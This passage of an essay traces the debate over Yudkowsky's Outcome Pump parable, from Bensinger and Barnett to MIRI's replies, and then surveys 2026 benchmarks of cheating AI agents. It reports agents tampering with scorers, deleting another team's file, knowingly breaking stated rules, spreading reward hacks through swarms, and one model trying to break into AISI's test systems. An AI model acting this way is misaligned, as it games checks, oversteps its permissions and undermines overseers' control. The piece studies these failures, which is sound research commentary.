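The Outcome Pump doesn't understand anything. Its user cannot talk to it and has to describe a rescue in terms of distance. By the time the film came out, people were giving AI systems requests in ordinary English, and the systems usually worked out what people meant. This started an argument over whether the story still applies to AI, though parts of that argument go back to a 2013 essay.

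### Knowing and caring

In September 2013 Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published "The genie knows, but doesn't care". He argued that a dangerous AI would know what people meant by a wish, but that this knowledge would make no difference to what it did if its goal was something other than doing what they meant. He was answering a common objection to stories about disastrous wishes, that an AI clever enough to be dangerous must also be clever enough to know that "make people happy" doesn't mean putting everyone on a drip of pleasure drugs.

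Bensinger argues that programmers can't simply tell the AI to act on its understanding of what they want, because they have to write the goal into an early version that is not yet clever enough to interpret it. "Do what we mean" is itself an instruction that somebody must turn into code. By the time the AI understands what its makers wanted, it already has a goal and no reason to replace it with a better one. *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a forum post, attributes to Yudkowsky the same view, that the AI would fully understand people's protests about the drug drip and carry on.

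The argument assumes that the goal comes before the understanding, but with language models the understanding came first. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, could interpret everyday requests long before any AI was powerful enough to resist its developers, so developers could use that ability when training it or its successors. This weakens Bensinger's argument about timing, but not his other point that a system can know what people want without being disposed to provide it.

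### Barnett's thesis

On 5 October 2023, eight days after the film's release, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that GPT-4 should lead MIRI's researchers to think alignment is easier than they had believed. According to Writer, Barnett had written most of an earlier Rational Animations film.

Barnett argued that MIRI had described two separate tasks as hard, and that GPT-4 had made the first look easier than MIRI had portrayed it. The first was value identification, which means producing an explicit function that people can consult about any outcome and whose judgments are about as good as an ordinary person's. The second was getting an AI to care about maximizing that function. Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 had completely solved value identification, or that it cared about human values. So many readers misunderstood the post that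 he added a warning at the top that he was not saying MIRI had expected AIs to misunderstand human values.

Value identification takes more than understanding, because an AI that understands human values might lie about them or stay silent. GPT-4 gave reasonable answers when people asked it which outcomes were good.

As evidence of what MIRI had believed, Barnett cites a 2017 talk by Nate Soares, another MIRI researcher. Soares described the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He called this "pretty realistic" as a depiction of AI, and explained that Mickey's objective had left out other things Mickey cared about. Barnett reads Bensinger's essay in the same way. On this reading, the genie pursues exactly the goal it was given and doesn't care what the programmers intended by it. The essay supports this reading, since Bensinger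 blames the disaster on the programmers' imperfect understanding of value when they wrote the goal. MIRI's researchers therefore can't easily say that the only difficulty they ever expected was getting an AI to care about what people intend.

In a remark that Barnett quotes, Bensinger concedes that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted such good language abilities in AI so early.

Barnett considers the objection that an ordinary person's judgement is too low a standard for a powerful AI. He replies that the 2007 essay sets no higher one, since it asks only for the judgements "you would make", and those fit inside one human brain. He seems to be right about the burning building. If the user could enter GPT-4's verdicts in place of a distance, the Pump would avoid the gas main, the window and the crippled firemen without anyone having to think of them first, so the user would not need endless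 patches. Barnett concludes that complexity of value shows only that an AI must learn human values, because nobody can write them out by hand.

### A judge under pressure

Writer, whose channel had just released the film, commented on Barnett's post and took a position between the two sides. Some of MIRI's defenders had said that designers could always have used a human to judge outcomes, so a language model that judged nearly as well changed nothing. Writer thought this overlooked speed. A model can rate far more actions than a person can, so it could train another AI for much longer.

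But Writer also gave what seemed the strongest objection to Barnett. Developers train a language model to give answers that people approve of, so its answers are still a proxy for what people value. Developers now face the difficulty of specifying values when they design the training procedure. Writer thought that better training might still produce a good enough value function, and became only slightly more optimistic about alignment overall.

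The reset formula shows when such a flaw matters. Suppose the Pump keeps every outcome that the language model accepts and resets every outcome that it rejects. Let s be the natural probability of a good outcome that the model accepts, and e the natural probability of a bad outcome that it accepts by mistake. Then:

**Chance that the final outcome is good = s / (s + e)**

As an invented example, let e be one in a million. If a real rescue has a natural probability of 0.01, the user gets one 99.99% of the time. Now suppose the user wishes for a cure for the mother's terminal illness by tomorrow, which has a natural probability of one in a billion. With the same error rate, the user gets a real cure about 0.1% of the time. The rest of the time, the user gets something that the model wrongly classifies as a cure.

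Whether a judge is good enough depends on the task, because its mistakes have to be rare compared with real success. GPT-4's sensible answers to ethical questions are good evidence that it can judge ordinary requests, but much weaker evidence that it can judge ambitious ones. A human judge would face the same problem, so "about as good as humans" may be a fair reading of the 2007 essay but still too low a standard for a powerful optimizer.

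### The note of May 2024 and the replies

In May 2024, Yudkowsky added a note above the essay saying that people were misrepresenting it as proof that he had expected superintelligent machines to have trouble understanding or predicting human values. He wrote that the essay is about the algorithmic complexity of human values, and that its example would have been about an AI if the essay were about what AIs cannot do. This complexity matters to a larger argument because it affects how much people need to get a superintelligence "to want or value".

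Barnett replied under the note in October 2024, saying he didn't know whether it was aimed at him and repeating that he had never held the view it rejected. He asked readers to imagine a function that takes a state of the world and reliably returns its value. Designers would then need to make an AI care about "this function" rather than about something complicated, he argued, and "this function" is a short description even if the function itself is long.

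Yudkowsky answered that the essay makes a narrower point, about the complexity of what has to end up inside the AI, and that a perfect black box for judging outcomes would not change that point. He added that nobody knows how to make an AI aim at a chosen goal, and that nobody can simply plug in a function, because the function needs some physical form. If that form is a person pressing a button, the AI may discover that drugging the person or building a robot to seize the button works just as well. Krakovna and colleagues describe this as reward tampering.

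Barnett was more hopeful about supervision. He said that judging an answer is usually easier than producing it, and that people can use simpler tools with no goals of their own to help them watch an AI. The two disagree about systems more capable than their supervisors, and neither offered much evidence about those.

Another commenter pointed out that the complexity of human values could make alignment hard in two ways. It could make the values hard to describe to an AI, a difficulty Barnett's function would remove. It could also make them unlikely to arise in training. If developers can't control which goals training produces, and training favours simple goals, then something as complicated as human values will hardly ever appear by chance. Having Barnett's function stored on a disk would not help with this second problem. The commenter compared this to a biologist who knows exactly which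 500 gene variants a cell needs but has no way to insert them.

The trouble with this second argument is that it barely depends on complexity. A goal that takes N bits to specify has roughly a 1 in 2ᴺ chance of coming up at random, which is already about one in a million at 20 bits. If developers had no control over an AI's goals, they would fail to give it even a simple one.

In practice, AI developers have some control, because training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A biologist who could cheaply read each cell's genes and breed from the best ones would gain a lot from knowing the 500 variants. A good value function should help developers in the same way, to the extent that training on its scores shapes what the system is trying to do. That extent is uncertain, because training acts on behaviour visible to the scorer.

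A further reply challenged the note's contrast between predicting values and wanting them. A system that predicts people's judgements accurately must already contain some description of those judgements, so their complexity makes understanding harder too and can't alone explain why wanting would be harder still. The better explanation is that observation corrects a system's false predictions, but a wrong goal gets corrected only if somebody notices it and knows how to change it.

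### Is it a lesson in outer alignment?

In the same exchange, Yudkowsky objected to Barnett's description of the story as an outer alignment problem. Other people introduced that term years after the 2007 story, and he doesn't think the line between outer and inner alignment is clean. Barnett said he was using it only as a label for the problem in the story. Rational Animations had used the same label for the series that the film opened, so the objection applies to the film too.

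The label fits the plot, in which the only thing wrong is the stated objective. Yudkowsky's summary in the exchange, that "crisp physical predicates" will not express what a person wants, is also a claim about stating objectives.

The label fits the note less well, because the note is about what has to get into a system's goals, and the Pump skips the step of putting it there. Viewers who take the film as a complete account of the problem could conclude that AI would be safe if human values were stated fully and accurately. The channel's film on goal misgeneralization shows why that might not be enough, but that film came out more than 15 months later.

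Some readers rejected the note altogether. Reviewing Barnett's post, one called it implausible to deny that the essay is an AI parable, and another preferred to keep reading the essay as "a glorious parable about AI and genies". Yudkowsky denies only that the example is literally about an AI, and he places it within an argument about superintelligence. Still, the essay does discuss genies intelligent enough to do things no human would think of, so readers had a basis in the text for connecting it to AI.

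### Agents that cheat

A year later, Barnett restated his main point more simply. People had worried that an AI would follow a badly worded goal to its literal extreme, but language models usually do what the user means. This is still true of most everyday requests in late 2026, and developers say it is what they want. Since October 2026, OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, has treated faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. The Spec describes OpenAI's aims and is not evidence that its models meet them.

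The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, provides some evidence. It measures how often 20 models cheat when acting as agents on ordinary tasks, averaging the share of runs with cheating across 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose.

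| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Small differences in the table mean little. An agent that cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario, and never on the other 24, would score 0.8%. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between the top and bottom scores is far too large to be noise.

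One of the test cases is close to Yudkowsky's story. An agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams, and it deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. This increased free space, just as the Outcome Pump increased the mother's distance from the building. It is unclear from the result whether the agent failed to realise that the file mattered or knew and deleted it anyway.

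Other tests show that some agents do know they are breaking the rules. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes hacking exercises with explicit rules about what was off limits. Every model AISI tested for cheating tried to cheat at least some of the time. In some cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the example of GPT-5.6 Sol, which raised concerns about prohibited actions before carrying them out. Other models described their cheating as allowed, which AISI thinks may sometimes have been a genuine misunderstanding.

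When an agent recognises a rule and breaks it, its behaviour supports Yudkowsky's claim that a powerful helper is safe only if it shares the user's criteria for judgement, and Bensinger's distinction between knowing and caring. But it is not evidence that the request was too short or left something out. The agent had already identified what was wrong with its plan, so a longer wish would have given it no new information.

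The differences between models in Gray Swan's results also support this. The benchmark gives each model the same scenarios, and some models almost never cheated. Those models learned what they needed to behave well mostly in training, so people did not have to write a whole morality into each request. The 2007 essay allows for this, since a genie that shares the user's values needs no careful wording. Barnett's optimism therefore looks justified for the wording of everyday tasks, though 25 scenarios can't show what the best models would do with a far more ambitious wish.

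The cheating may start in training. If developers reward code that passes automated tests, they also reward code that passes by cheating, and the agent may learn to cheat before any user makes a request. Faisal reports research by Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. If flawed rewards are the main cause, the story's lesson about proxies still holds, but the developer made the careless wish. Agents could also learn a wrong goal from a sound reward, and researchers can't tell which happened from cheating rates alone.

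Whether agents cheat also depends on what they see around them. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, some of which were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. A third of those agents cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Some may have inferred that the people in charge didn't mind, which would be a mistake about intent. That explanation works less well for the 34% who cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat.

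In another case, AISI accidentally misconfigured an exercise so that it had no legitimate solution. In the formula for the judge, s is then zero, so every outcome that counts as success is a cheat. The model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to break into AISI's testing systems, and set off a security alert. The attempt failed because those systems were well built.
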